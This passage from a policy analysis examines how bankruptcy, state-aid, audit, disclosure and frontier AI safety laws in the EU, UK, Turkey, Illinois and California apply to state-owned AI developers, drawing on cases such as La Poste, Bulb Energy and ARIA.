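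An outsider who knows only which country an AI developer is in therefore knows fairly little about whether bankruptcy law applies to it. The law could apply to one state-owned developer in Abu Dhabi and not to another because of a paragraph in their founding documents, which the public may not be able to read.

### La Poste and the unlimited guarantee

Exempting a company from bankruptcy can benefit it financially even if the state never pays the company's debts. The clearest legal authority on this is a dispute about La Poste, the French post office.

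Until March 2010, French law treated La Poste like an EPIC, a kind of public body that runs a commercial or industrial service. La Poste had its own legal personality and finances, but the ordinary insolvency procedures did not apply to it. In January 2010 the European Commission decided that this status gave La Poste an unlimited guarantee from the French state. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *France v Commission* (2014), the Commission reasoned that a creditor of La Poste could be sure of repayment. This was an implicit guarantee, one that creditors infer from law or practice although the state has not promised to pay.

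The Commission classified the guarantee as state aid, a selective advantage that a government gives to a business and that may distort competition. It found the aid incompatible with the EU's internal market. France turned La Poste into a public limited company five weeks later but still challenged the decision in court. It lost in the General Court in 2012. Turmo (2012) commented in *The Unlimited State Guarantee Enjoyed by La Poste Constitutes State Aid* that the ruling called into question the status of EPICs in general. France appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and lost again in April 2014.

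France first argued that the Commission had reversed the burden of proof by requiring France to show there was no guarantee. The judges disagreed, because the Commission had relied on several facts that all supported the existence of a guarantee. To prove an implicit guarantee, the Commission may use a "firm, precise and consistent body of evidence" that national law would oblige the state to cover the entity's losses with its own money.

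France also argued that the Commission had not shown that La Poste gained anything. The judges held that the Commission only has to prove that an unlimited guarantee exists. If a body has such a guarantee and is outside the ordinary insolvency procedures, the law presumes that it can borrow at a lower interest rate or with less security.

An exemption from bankruptcy law could save an AI developer large sums, because it needs a lot of expensive hardware. If the exemption lowered the interest rate on €10 billion of data-centre loans by one percentage point, the developer would save €100 million a year. This saving would not appear as a subsidy in any budget, so a parliament would have no obvious occasion to vote on it.

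The judgment is strong evidence about EU law but weaker evidence about how lenders behave, because the court presumed cheaper credit and did not measure it. The court also did not have to decide whether banks had stopped checking La Poste's accounts. That seems likely, but the case does not prove it. The judgment is not evidence of whether La Poste delivered the post safely or well.

EU law allows a government to pay for a public service. According to Agence Europe's *Commission gives thumbs up to state aid for La Poste*, the Commission approved two aid measures for La Poste, worth €1.45 billion in total, a month after the judgment. One was a grant of €597 million for delivering newspapers and magazines from 2013 to 2015. The Commission accepted both measures because they covered only part of the cost of La Poste's public duties. Guarantees can also be lawful, but Lexxion's *Unlimited State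 Guarantees*, a legal commentary, explains that they must be limited in time and amount and cover a specified event. It is much harder for a legislature to debate an unwritten promise with no upper limit than a grant of €597 million.

An exemption from bankruptcy does not always guarantee that lenders will be repaid. In Russia, unpaid claims against an exempt body can lapse, so its lenders could in principle lose more than lenders to an ordinary company and have more reason to be careful. They might still expect a rescue. Lenders can also expect a rescue of a private developer that seems too important to fail, which is why talk of a federal backstop for OpenAI is relevant.

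### A research institute with the same status

The closest case to a state AI laboratory concerns the Institut français du pétrole, now IFP Énergies nouvelles. It does research and training for the energy industry, and also earns money from technology transfer and contract research. France converted it from a private-law body into an EPIC in 2006.

In 2011 the Commission decided that IFP's new status also came with an unlimited guarantee, and that the guarantee's cover for its commercial work was largely state aid. It said that IFP benefited in its dealings with suppliers and customers because its competitors could go bankrupt and IFP could not. Unlike in La Poste's case, the Commission was willing to allow the aid under certain conditions, but France and IFP still sued. In *France and IFP Énergies nouvelles v Commission* (2016), the General Court of the European Union sided with them, holding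 that the Commission had not proved any actual economic advantage.

In *Commission v France and IFP Énergies nouvelles* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union set that judgment aside. For banks, the presumption from La Poste holds even if the institute has never borrowed more cheaply because of its status, since it could do so in future. The presumption does not apply automatically to suppliers and customers, so the Commission has to examine how they behave in the market concerned and check whether the institute gains a similar advantage from them. The Court sent the case back to the General Court to decide on this basis.

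Suppliers may matter more than banks to an AI laboratory. Suppose a cloud company rents €500 million of computing to a state institute that cannot go bankrupt and lets it pay at the end of the year, though it would ask a private start-up for half the money in advance. The institute gets an interest-free loan, and the cloud company has little reason to check how the institute is doing. Under the 2018 ruling, the Commission could not presume that suppliers offer such terms and would need evidence of how cloud companies treat customers that cannot go bankrupt.

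State aid law also has a limited reach. It binds only EU members, so no equivalent of the Commission reviews the status of a developer owned by the United States, Russia or the UAE. It covers only economic activity. Its purpose is to protect competitors, so a state laboratory could satisfy the Commission by paying a fee for its guarantee and still remain outside bankruptcy law.

### What a failed frontier developer would leave behind

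Selling a bankrupt company's property is usually harmless, but a frontier developer's most valuable property might be the weights of a model that can help people attack computer systems. An administrator's ordinary duty is to get as much money for them as possible, and the UAE's 2023 bankruptcy law lists maximising the value of the estate among its objectives. The highest bid could come from a company that planned to remove the model's safeguards. Export controls and foreign investment screening would rule out some buyers, but perhaps not a domestic one.

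Weights that a developer has kept secret probably count as a trade secret, which the US Bankruptcy Code includes in its definition of intellectual property. Keeping them secret during a bankruptcy would be difficult. A court can seal an office, but the weights may be on rented machines in somebody else's data centre, and an unpaid engineer with access could copy them unnoticed. Unlike the theft of a machine from a factory, the copying would not show up in an inventory, because the developer would still have the weights.

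The developer would also hold records of what people had typed into its models. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information if the company had promised its customers not to pass it on. The rather old-fashioned definition in govinfo's text of the Code covers details such as names, addresses and phone numbers that people gave to get a product for personal or household use, along with other information that would identify them. A conversation about an illness might not count once the administrator had removed the patient's name, and anything an employee typed at work could also fall outside the definition. Other privacy laws may fill part of the gap.

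Running a model costs money every day. If the developer stopped paying for computing, the cloud company could cut it off, and every hospital or bank that relied on the model would lose it at once. If the model is dangerous, switching it off might be the safest outcome. It would be more worrying if the administrator kept the model running for its revenue but dismissed the people who monitor it for misuse because they bring in none. If the developer had already published the weights, shutting down its servers would not stop others from running the model, and perhaps nobody would be left to warn users about a newly discovered flaw.

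If the developer were state-owned and exempt from bankruptcy law, the government would make all of these decisions. It might make them well, for example by moving the weights to secure government machines, keeping the monitoring team on, and refusing to sell to the highest bidder. But it could also give the weights and the conversation records to the police or the army without filing anything in court, and no independent trustee would have listed the developer's assets.

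### Special administration and the case of Bulb Energy

The best argument for an exemption is that ordinary bankruptcy would do damage when a state-owned AI developer fails. Courts are slow, customers need the service to continue without interruption, and the model weights should not go to the highest bidder. A government might add that its developer does secret work that an outside accountant should not see. These are reasonable concerns, and the one about bankruptcy also applies to electricity, water and railways. The National Audit Office points out that an administrator with only the ordinary objectives would not necessarily have a reason to keep an essential service running.

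Some countries deal with this through special administration, an insolvency procedure that puts keeping the service running before repaying creditors. Britain introduced a version for energy suppliers in 2011 and first used it for Bulb, which had 1.5 million customers. Officials thought Bulb was too big for the usual method of moving customers to another supplier within days. They expected special administration to cost £1.0 billion net, compared with up to £1.3 billion for the alternatives, although it needed more money at the start.

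The energy regulator, Ofgem, applied to the High Court with the minister's consent to put the supplier Bulb into administration. On 24 November 2021 the court appointed three administrators from the advisory firm Teneo. They had to keep customers supplied at the lowest practicable cost until they could rescue or sell the business, and the government lent the money for this. After 13 months, Bulb's customers and some of its assets went to a rival, Octopus Energy.

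Customers kept their gas and electricity throughout. Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, told the auditors that it had heard of no significant changes in service. Meanwhile, Bulb had more people checking on it than most healthy companies do:

- The administrators answered to the court and not to the energy department, and the court had to approve their fees.
- A board of officials from the department, the Treasury and other bodies reviewed the administrators' requests for money and their plans for a sale.
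- Ofgem went on regulating Bulb like any other supplier, and assessed the sale to Octopus.
- The National Audit Office published its investigation while the government was still waiting for its money.
- The Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for the House of Commons, took evidence from Ofgem, Teneo, Octopus, the energy department and the Treasury in May 2023.

An exempt state company can avoid the court and the administrators entirely, and the government and parliament decide whether the others get involved. The Bulb case therefore counters the argument that continuity requires an exemption. It does not directly address the argument about secrecy, but a court could appoint administrators with security clearance.

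The scrutiny was expensive, with fees for the administrators, lawyers and financial advisers reaching £52.7 million by January 2023, or about £35 per customer. But the fees were small compared with the gross cost to taxpayers, which the administrators estimated at £3.02 billion, made up of £1.09 billion to run Bulb, £1.22 billion to complete the transfer and £0.71 billion for energy that winter.

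The government seems to have recovered most or all of that money. *UK Government reaps £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal, closing the bailout chapter* (Octopus Energy, 2024) reports that the company had paid the government over £3 billion by the end of September 2024. Octopus has an interest in calling the deal a success, and its own figures show that £1.28 billion of the government's profit came from an arrangement that paid off because energy prices fell. In November 2022, official forecasters had expected a gross cost of £6.49 billion. A special administration for an AI developer could just as easily coincide with a rise in computing prices, which could increase the government's costs.

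The administrators were also less independent than their legal position suggests. Before the court appointed them, the department decided that Bulb should buy its energy a day ahead and not fix prices in advance. The department rejected Ofgem's advice to fix at least some prices, and taking that risk saved an estimated £240.7 million. The department could decide this because it was paying. If a government paid the computing bills of a failed AI developer, it could presumably tell the administrators which models to keep running, even if they were independent under the court order.

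Finding a buyer was hard too. The sale advisers contacted 77 companies and investors, and only Octopus made a final bid. The sale raised the six largest suppliers' share of the household electricity market from 82.8% to 87.8%. Very few organisations could run a frontier model, and most of them would be the failed developer's rivals. Administrators might have to choose between selling the model to a competitor, transferring it to the state and deleting its weights.

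The energy procedure could not simply be copied for AI, because its main aim is to keep the service going. Administrators of an AI developer might have to decide whether a model had become too dangerous to supply, a question energy administrators do not face with electricity. They would need a duty to keep the weights secure and pay for monitoring, the power to withdraw a model even if customers and creditors objected, and staff who understood the models. Officials had rehearsed the failure of an energy supplier between 2018 and 2020 and written a handbook for it, but the handbook had no guidance on how to buy energy, and the department and Ofgem later disagreed about how to do so.

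Bulb was a private company, so its case cannot show how a government would treat its own developer. Ofgem needed the minister's consent before it could go to court. If the same minister owned the failing company, a court case would make its losses public and let outsiders question its managers, and a quiet grant from the budget would avoid both. A special administration law would therefore do little to make a state-owned developer accountable unless someone other than the owner could start the procedure.

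## Which audit, disclosure and AI safety laws leave state developers out

A government that exempts its own AI developer from audit or freedom of information rules gives up checks that apply while the developer is still solvent. Auditors come every year and anyone can request information at any time, whereas a bankruptcy court gets involved only after a company has run out of money. Turkey and Britain have both granted exemptions from these rules, but Britain kept an independent public auditor for the body it exempted and Turkey did not.

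AI safety laws are newer than audit and disclosure laws, and American legislators wrote theirs mainly with private companies in mind. One word in a definition can determine whether such a law covers a state-owned developer.

### Turkey's Wealth Fund

Turkey created its Wealth Fund in 2016 to hold state assets, borrow against them and invest. The fund's holdings include banks, ports, energy companies and communications infrastructure, according to Haberler's *TBMM Plan ve Bütçe Komisyonunda, Türkiye Varlık Fonunun denetimi görüşülüyor*, a news report on a parliamentary debate. If the fund founded an AI developer, the developer would come under the fund's own statute, Law 6741. In the English text that the Türkiye Wealth Fund publishes, Article 6 sets out three rounds of audit:

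1. An independent auditor examines the accounts.
2. At least three government auditors, whom the President appoints, then examine the audited accounts and the organisation's activities. They report to the President by the end of November.
3. The Presidency sends the audit reports to parliament by the end of December, and the Planning and Budget Committee has until the end of January to debate them.

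The committee may therefore have only a month, and the accounts are about a year old when they arrive. In 2020 Parliament moved the government auditors' deadline from June to August, and in 2025 to November.

The bigger weakness is the President's role. The President approves the fund's three-year investment plan, decides which state assets go into it, chooses the second set of auditors and reads their report before parliament does. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan also made himself chairman of the fund's board in 2018. The auditors may well be competent and honest, but they are reviewing the decisions of the person who appointed them.

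Article 8 exempts the fund from controls that would normally apply to a Turkish public body: the law on the Court of Accounts (Turkey's supreme audit institution), the law on parliamentary audits of state enterprises, three laws on public tenders, and most rules on public employees. It also still lists the competition and capital markets laws among the exemptions, although a sentence that parliament added in January 2026 seems to make them apply again.

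How a developer came to belong to the fund also matters. The rules in Article 6 and the new exemptions cover companies that the fund founded or in which it bought a majority. Mustafa Kalaycı, a member of parliament from a party allied with the government, told the committee that the Court of Accounts still audits state enterprises that the government transferred to the fund. If he is right, the Court would audit a state telecoms company that trained a model after such a transfer, but not a start-up that the fund had bought.

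Opposition members have challenged the exemptions in court with mixed results. They asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the words that exempt the fund from the Court of Accounts. The court ruled in January 2018 (Anayasa Mahkemesi, 2018), and the words are still in the law. In Anayasa Mahkemesi (2025), the court annulled two provisions that parliament had added to the article on exemptions in 2022. The official gazette published the ruling on 5 December 2025, and parliament replaced both provisions with new exemptions on 23 January 2026. According to Cumhuriyet's *CHP'li Emir duyurdu*, Murat Emir, a senior member of the main opposition party, said that the President's signature had left the ruling without effect and put the fund entirely beyond the Court of Accounts' reach.

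The committee debate that Haberler reported was about the 2024 accounts. Hakkı Saruhan Oluç, an opposition member, objected that a profit-making company was auditing other profit-making companies, which he did not consider a public audit. Veli Ağbaba, also of the opposition, said that the reports contained nothing about the activities behind the figures or about disputes that had gone to court. Kalaycı replied that parliament reviews the fund and could give the job to the Court of Accounts, but that the constitution does not require this. Haberler's *Karabat, Türkiye Varlık Fonu ve TMSF'nin Sayıştay denetimine tabi tutulmasını istedi* (2026) reports a renewed call in October 2026 for the Court to audit the fund and every company with a public stake, and for a new parliamentary committee to read its reports.

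The fund announced in July 2026 that the research firm Global SWF had scored it at 84% for governance, sustainability and resilience, placing it 20th among 100 funds, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Türkiye Varlık Fonu, yönetişim ve sürdürülebilirlik puanını en çok artıran global fonlar*. The fund's governance may have improved, but a good score does not make its auditors independent of the President.

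### Britain's ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that pays for high-risk research. Its Safeguarded AI programme funds work on AI safety, and ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) describes changing parts of that programme to strengthen the technical foundations and tools for future approaches. ARIA is not a frontier developer, but its statute also allows it to do research itself, borrow money and form companies, so a government that wanted its own AI laboratory could use ARIA as a template.

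The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* excluded ARIA from the Public Contracts Regulations, which were then the main rules on public tendering. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act by omission. According to Democracy for Sale, an investigative newsletter, ministers never added it to the list of bodies the Act covers. The Freedom of Information Act automatically covers companies whose only shareholders are ministers or government departments, so a state-owned British AI developer set up as an ordinary company would need its own exemption.

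The ARIA Act leaves a good deal in place:

- The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, must examine and certify ARIA's accounts every year. The minister must put the result before Parliament, along with ARIA's annual report.
- ARIA must give the minister any information that the minister needs for overseeing it, even if the information is confidential. There are exceptions for legal advice and protected personal data.
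- The Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate complaints about ARIA.
- ARIA has no Crown immunity, so it cannot escape a lawsuit by claiming to be part of the state.

The minister can also give ARIA binding directions on national security grounds. The Act does not require the minister to publish these directions or tell Parliament about them. If ARIA trained a model, a minister could order or forbid its release without the public learning who had made the decision.

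Parallel Parliament's *All 6 Lord Callanan contributions to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* records why Lord Callanan, the minister in charge of the bill in the House of Lords, supported exempting ARIA from tendering and freedom of information rules. In November 2021 he said that ARIA would often commission research by contract and needed to buy goods and services as quickly as a private company. He compared it with DARPA, the American defence research agency, which can make agreements outside the US government's usual contracting standards. He also said that ARIA would hire people for their technical expertise and should not employ them to process freedom of information requests. Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025) reproduces a minister's answer from that year repeating this argument and calling ARIA a small body with limited administrative capacity.

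Critics answered most of these arguments. The Campaign for Freedom of Information, quoted by Statewatch, said the law already protects commercial secrets and research interests. Democracy for Sale points out that DARPA is subject to the US freedom of information law. Callanan replied that people who request documents in the United States may have to pay for them, and that British bodies receive hundreds of vague requests from people hoping to find something.

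The argument from size is the weakest. ARIA had 86 staff in March 2026 and had committed over £500 million, whereas English parish councils, many of which employ one part-time clerk, have to answer freedom of information requests. The argument about tendering is better, since a research programme that has to change direction every few months would struggle to run a formal tender each time. Neither argument is about secrecy, and a government that wanted to protect sensitive AI research could rely on the Freedom of Information Act's existing exceptions for national security and commercial interests.

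Parliament also voted without seeing all of the government's reasoning. In May 2021 somebody asked the business department for the evidence behind the exemption, and the department refused. In *Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy* (2022), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces freedom of information law, ordered the department to release the information because the public interest favoured disclosure. The order came on 29 April 2022, nine weeks after the ARIA Act had become law. The ICO's full decision records that a Lords vote on the subject had been lost by 126 to 134.

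ARIA's critics could still request information under Britain's separate regulations on access to environmental information, which define public bodies differently. Democracy for Sale used them to ask who had received money from a programme on measuring the climate. ARIA replied that the information was not environmental. The ICO upheld a complaint and established that the regulations apply to ARIA, which by then had disclosed about £5 million of awards. Peers heard in July 2025 that ARIA complies with the regulations and publishes all its responses, according to Westminster Brief's *ARIA* (2025). ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026), a later decision about research on cooling the climate, found that ARIA had no further information to give.

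For an AI laboratory, this route would probably cover the electricity and water used in a training run, but it would not cover the results of a test of whether the model helps people build weapons.

Journalists have still traced much of ARIA's funding. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, found that more than £50 million had gone to American technology companies and venture capital projects. One venture capital firm got £10.9 million to run fellowships for AI researchers, a day after it incorporated a British subsidiary. ARIA responded that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in Britain and that its contracts protect British interests. Tendering rules might not have changed these awards, because they generally do not apply to grants.

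The main difference between ARIA and the Turkish fund is the National Audit Office's role. ARIA's minister does not choose the Comptroller and Auditor General and cannot stop the audit certificate from reaching Parliament. But the office examines only how ARIA uses its money. ARIA's internal auditors, a private firm, issued four reports in 2025–26, on the diversity of job applicants, data governance, programme monitoring and partnerships. Parliament could not use reports on these subjects to judge whether a model was safe to release.

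### How Illinois defines a developer

A few laws require a safety audit, an independent check of whether a developer follows its own safety procedures. Illinois was the first American state to require one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state's governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold now, but cites a projection that more than 200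 will by 2030.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model when releasing it | Yes | Yes, with summaries of its risk assessments |
| Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it, from 2028 | No | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor every year, from 2028 | No | Yes |
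| Send the state regular summaries of risks from models in internal use | No | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | No | Yes |

The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and gets access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties.

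Suppose a government laboratory uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and sells nothing. The model is clearly a frontier model, but the laboratory has no duties under the Act if it is part of a ministry or a federal agency. The Act defines a frontier developer as a "person", and its list of persons runs from individuals and companies to "any other nongovernmental organization", so such a laboratory is not a person in this sense.

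The Act is less clear about a laboratory that is a company wholly owned by the state. The list includes "corporation", and a state-owned company is a corporation, but the word "other" in "any other nongovernmental organization" suggests that everything earlier on the list is nongovernmental too. A court would have to decide whether a company whose only shareholder is a ministry counts as governmental, and the Act contains no test for that.

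Even if the court decides that the company is a person, it has no sales, so unless government grants count as revenue, which the Act does not settle, it is not a large developer. It would have to report incidents and publish a short notice if it released the model to outsiders. It would not need a safety framework or an auditor, and the main penalty clause would not apply to it even if it hid an incident. A private company with the same model and $600 million in sales would be subject to all of these rules.

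The affiliate clause could reverse this result. An affiliate includes any person "under common control with" the developer. If the government that owns the laboratory also owns an oil company with $50 billion in revenue, and state-owned companies count as persons, the oil company's revenue would make the laboratory a large developer even if it had never sold anything. The same laboratory would not be a large developer if its government owned no other large companies. The legislators probably intended neither outcome.

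A revenue threshold makes sense for private companies because it spares start-ups that could not afford an auditor. It works badly for a state laboratory, because its budget comes from taxpayers and offering its model for free does not make the model safer. The Act also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so even a private developer does not have to assess what a federal agency might lawfully do with its model.

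One provision could help outsiders identify state owners. From 2027, a large developer that is privately held must tell the state who owns 5% or more of it. A listed company has to name only owners of 50% or more, so a government that owned 49% would not have to be named.

### California's version

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, and it also fines only large developers. It gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while Illinois gives them 72 hours. It caps fines at $1 million per violation and does not require an independent audit.

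A state laboratory without revenue would therefore owe even less in California than in Illinois. It might owe nothing, because California too applies the duties to a "person" who trains a frontier model, and American courts usually presume that this word excludes governments unless the legislature indicates otherwise. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not persons under the state's law on false claims for public money, but that publicly funded charter schools were, because independent organisations ran them. A state-owned AI company with its own board might resemble a charter school more than a school district, in which case California's AI law would cover it.

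SB 53 also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster for AI research. If a frontier model were ever trained on that cluster for the state, the law might not bind California.

### The EU's broader definition

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, by contrast applies to developers whether or not a state owns them, and it has no revenue threshold. It defines a provider as a person, "public authority, agency or other body" that develops an AI system or general-purpose model and puts it on the market, whether for payment or free of charge. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider of such a model has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers outside the EU have the same duties if they offer the model in the EU.

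The laboratory in the example would be exempt under both American revenue tests because it earns nothing. Its lack of revenue would not exempt it in Europe, but it could still fall outside the Act in three ways.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them, so a private contractor benefits as much as a ministry. The word "exclusively" narrows this exemption a good deal. If the army and the tax office used systems built on the same model, the tax office's system would still be covered. But a government decides, at least at first, what counts as national security, and an outsider would find that decision hard to check.

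The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a model reaches the market. A public laboratory could plausibly claim the research exemption for years while its models became more capable. A private developer can claim it too, but it eventually has to sell a product.

The last gap is in the Act's definition of putting a model on the market, which is supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. Posting the laboratory's weights online for companies to build on would probably qualify, though EU guidance on product rules leaves such questions to be settled case by case. Giving the model only to the laboratory's own ministry might not qualify. The recitals, which explain the Act, close part of this gap. Under them, a developer that builds its model into a system it puts into use should normally count as having placed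 the model on the market, unless the use is purely internal, is not essential to a service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that helped to decide who receives disability benefits would not meet that exception.

The rules on fines can treat public bodies more leniently, because each member state decides how far its national regulators can fine its own public authorities. A ministry that breaks the rules on high-risk systems might therefore pay nothing. The European Commission enforces the rules for developers of general-purpose models, under a separate article that gives member states no such choice. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

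For a laboratory with no turnover, the maximum fine is €15 million. A private developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million for the same violation. Even the smaller fine would be a loss to the government that owned the laboratory because, unlike a fine from a national regulator, it would go to the EU budget.

### When a US state cannot regulate a federal body

Illinois could amend its definition to include governments, but it would still struggle to apply the law to a federal laboratory. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law, and the Supreme Court has long held that states cannot regulate federal operations without permission from Congress.

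*Hancock v. Train* (1976) shows how clear that permission has to be. Kentucky wanted federal sites, including army bases and Tennessee Valley Authority power stations, to obtain state air pollution permits. Congress had already required federal facilities to meet state air pollution requirements to the same extent as anyone else. The Supreme Court ruled that they still did not need permits, because Congress had not authorised states clearly enough to require them. Congress changed the law the following year.

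An Illinois safety audit would resemble Kentucky's permit. Even if Congress required federal AI laboratories to meet state safety standards, a laboratory could argue that the law did not also require it to submit to state auditors. Hiring a contractor to run the laboratory would not necessarily remove this protection. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), which concerned a federally owned nuclear plant under private management, the Court said that such a facility is also shielded from direct state regulation unless Congress clearly allows it. Several of the large US national laboratories are also federally owned and run by contractors.

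A corporation that the federal government controls is a harder case. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the artist Michael Lebron sued the passenger railway Amtrak for refusing to display his political billboard in a New York station. He could rely on the constitutional right to free speech only if Amtrak was part of the government, and its founding statute declared that it was not. The Supreme Court ruled for him on this point. It held that a corporation is part of the government for the purposes of constitutional rights if:

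- the government created it by a special law,
- it exists to pursue governmental objectives, and
- the government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

The Court added that Congress's declaration did count for matters that Congress controls, such as whether Amtrak had the government's immunity from lawsuits. A corporation can therefore be governmental for one purpose and private for another. If Congress created a federal AI corporation modeled on Amtrak, users could probably challenge it for censoring their political views, and Illinois could reasonably argue that its safety law applied. If Congress left out the declaration, the corporation could invoke *Hancock*. A company like Intel, in which the government merely bought shares, does not meet the first condition of the *Lebron* test, and these cases would not protect it from state law.

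The wording of a founding statute therefore matters for safety as well as for bankruptcy. Congress could settle the question in one sentence by stating that state AI safety laws, including their audits, apply to the corporation.

### Foreign state-owned developers

Crowell & Moring reads the American state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois. That would include developers owned by foreign governments. To enforce the laws against them, an attorney general has to overcome the immunity from lawsuits in American courts that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 gives to foreign states and to companies in which a foreign state directly owns a majority of the shares. Under *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), a subsidiary of such a company does not qualify, so a developer that a state owns through a holding company could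 lack this immunity.

The most important exception is for commercial activity. A court can hear a case based on a foreign state's commercial activity in the United States, or on an act abroad that is connected with commercial activity there and has a direct effect in the United States. The court looks at the nature of the activity, not its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Argentina's bond issue was commercial because private companies also issue bonds, even though no private company would do so to stabilise a national currency, as Argentina had.

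This test is fairly easy to apply to AI at the extremes. A foreign state developer that sells customers in Chicago access to its model is doing what private developers do, and could be sued there even if the government's purpose was to spread its influence. A state laboratory that trains a model only for its country's army is not acting as a private developer would. If a thief stole the model's weights and used them to attack an American hospital, the hospital would probably have no case against the laboratory, because the exception for non-commercial injuries generally requires the wrongful act itself to have happened in the United States.

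No settled rule determines whether a foreign government's free release of model weights is a commercial activity. Private companies also publish weights without charge, which suggests that the activity is commercial by nature, but the government could answer that it was publishing research, as universities do.

A plaintiff that wins in court may also be unable to collect the money. Missouri sued China over the Covid-19 pandemic, and a federal appeals court let one claim, that China had hoarded protective equipment, proceed under the commercial exception. China did not appear, and in 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion by default. Missouri can enforce the judgment only against certain property, mostly property used for business in the United States. A $1 million penalty would be easy to collect from a foreign developer with an American office and steady income from American customers,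 but nearly impossible to collect from one without them.

In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1976 Act does not protect foreign state companies from criminal prosecution. The defendant was Halkbank, a Turkish bank majority-owned by the Wealth Fund. Illinois's safety law, however, provides only for civil penalties.

### Coverage law by law

| Law | What it requires | Does it cover a state-owned developer? |
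|---|---|---|
| Turkey, Court of Accounts law | Audit by the supreme audit institution | Excluded if the Wealth Fund founded the developer or bought a majority; apparently covered if the government transferred a state enterprise to the fund |
| Turkey, Law 6741 | Independent audit, a second audit by the President's appointees, and a committee debate | Covered if the Wealth Fund founded the developer or bought a majority |
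| UK, ARIA Act 2022 | Yearly audit by the Comptroller and Auditor General, and reports to Parliament | Covers ARIA only; another developer would need its own statute or fall under general rules |
| UK, Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Answers to requests from the public, with exceptions | ARIA excluded; a company wholly owned by ministers or departments covered |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Incident reports from all frontier developers; a safety framework and yearly safety audits from large ones | Government agencies excluded; state-owned companies unclear, and without revenue of their own or an affiliate's they would escape the audits |
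| California, SB 53 | Incident reports from all frontier developers; a safety framework from large ones; no compulsory audit | Government agencies probably excluded; state-owned companies unclear |
| EU, AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the most capable models | Covered if it puts a model on the EU market; excluded for purely military, national security or research use; unclear for some free or internal use |

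## What comparisons of public and private operators found

The economic theory predicts that regulators will be more lenient with state-owned operators, but it makes no clear prediction about whether those operators will be more or less safe than private ones. Researchers can test both points where governments and private companies provide the same service under the same rules. AI has too few developers for such a test, so the evidence comes from power plants, hospitals, water utilities and companies on stock exchanges.

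### Who breaks air and water rules more often

Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compared how well public and private facilities in the United States obey two environmental laws. The Clean Air Act limits pollution from large sites. The Safe Drinking Water Act limits contaminants in tap water and requires utilities to test for them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the standards under both laws, and state agencies do much of the daily enforcement.

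For air pollution, Konisky and Teodoro used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants, 11% of them public, and 1,009 hospitals, 18% of them public. They chose these industries because their public and private facilities do much the same work. Comparing a city's waste incinerator with a private aluminium smelter would show little about the effect of ownership. For water, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on the 4,277 utilities that served at least 10,000 people. Governments, mostly local ones, owned 89% of these.

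Public facilities did worse on all four measures of compliance, by margins that are unlikely to be due to chance:

| Type of violation | Extra cases a year per 100 public facilities, compared with similar private ones | Difference relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Air: any failure to comply | 1 | 9% |
| Air: "high-priority" status, usually for breaking pollution limits | 1 | 20% |
| Water: health violations, such as too much of a contaminant | 2 | 14% |
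| Water: monitoring violations, such as missed tests or late reports | 18 | 29% |

For these figures, Konisky and Teodoro controlled for the state and year, the facility's size, its violations in the previous year and the regulator's recent actions against it. They also controlled for poverty, income, unemployment and racial make-up in the surrounding county, since a public hospital may serve a poorer area and have less money for equipment. For water utilities, they added the age of the system, whether the utility used groundwater and whether it bought its water from a wholesaler.

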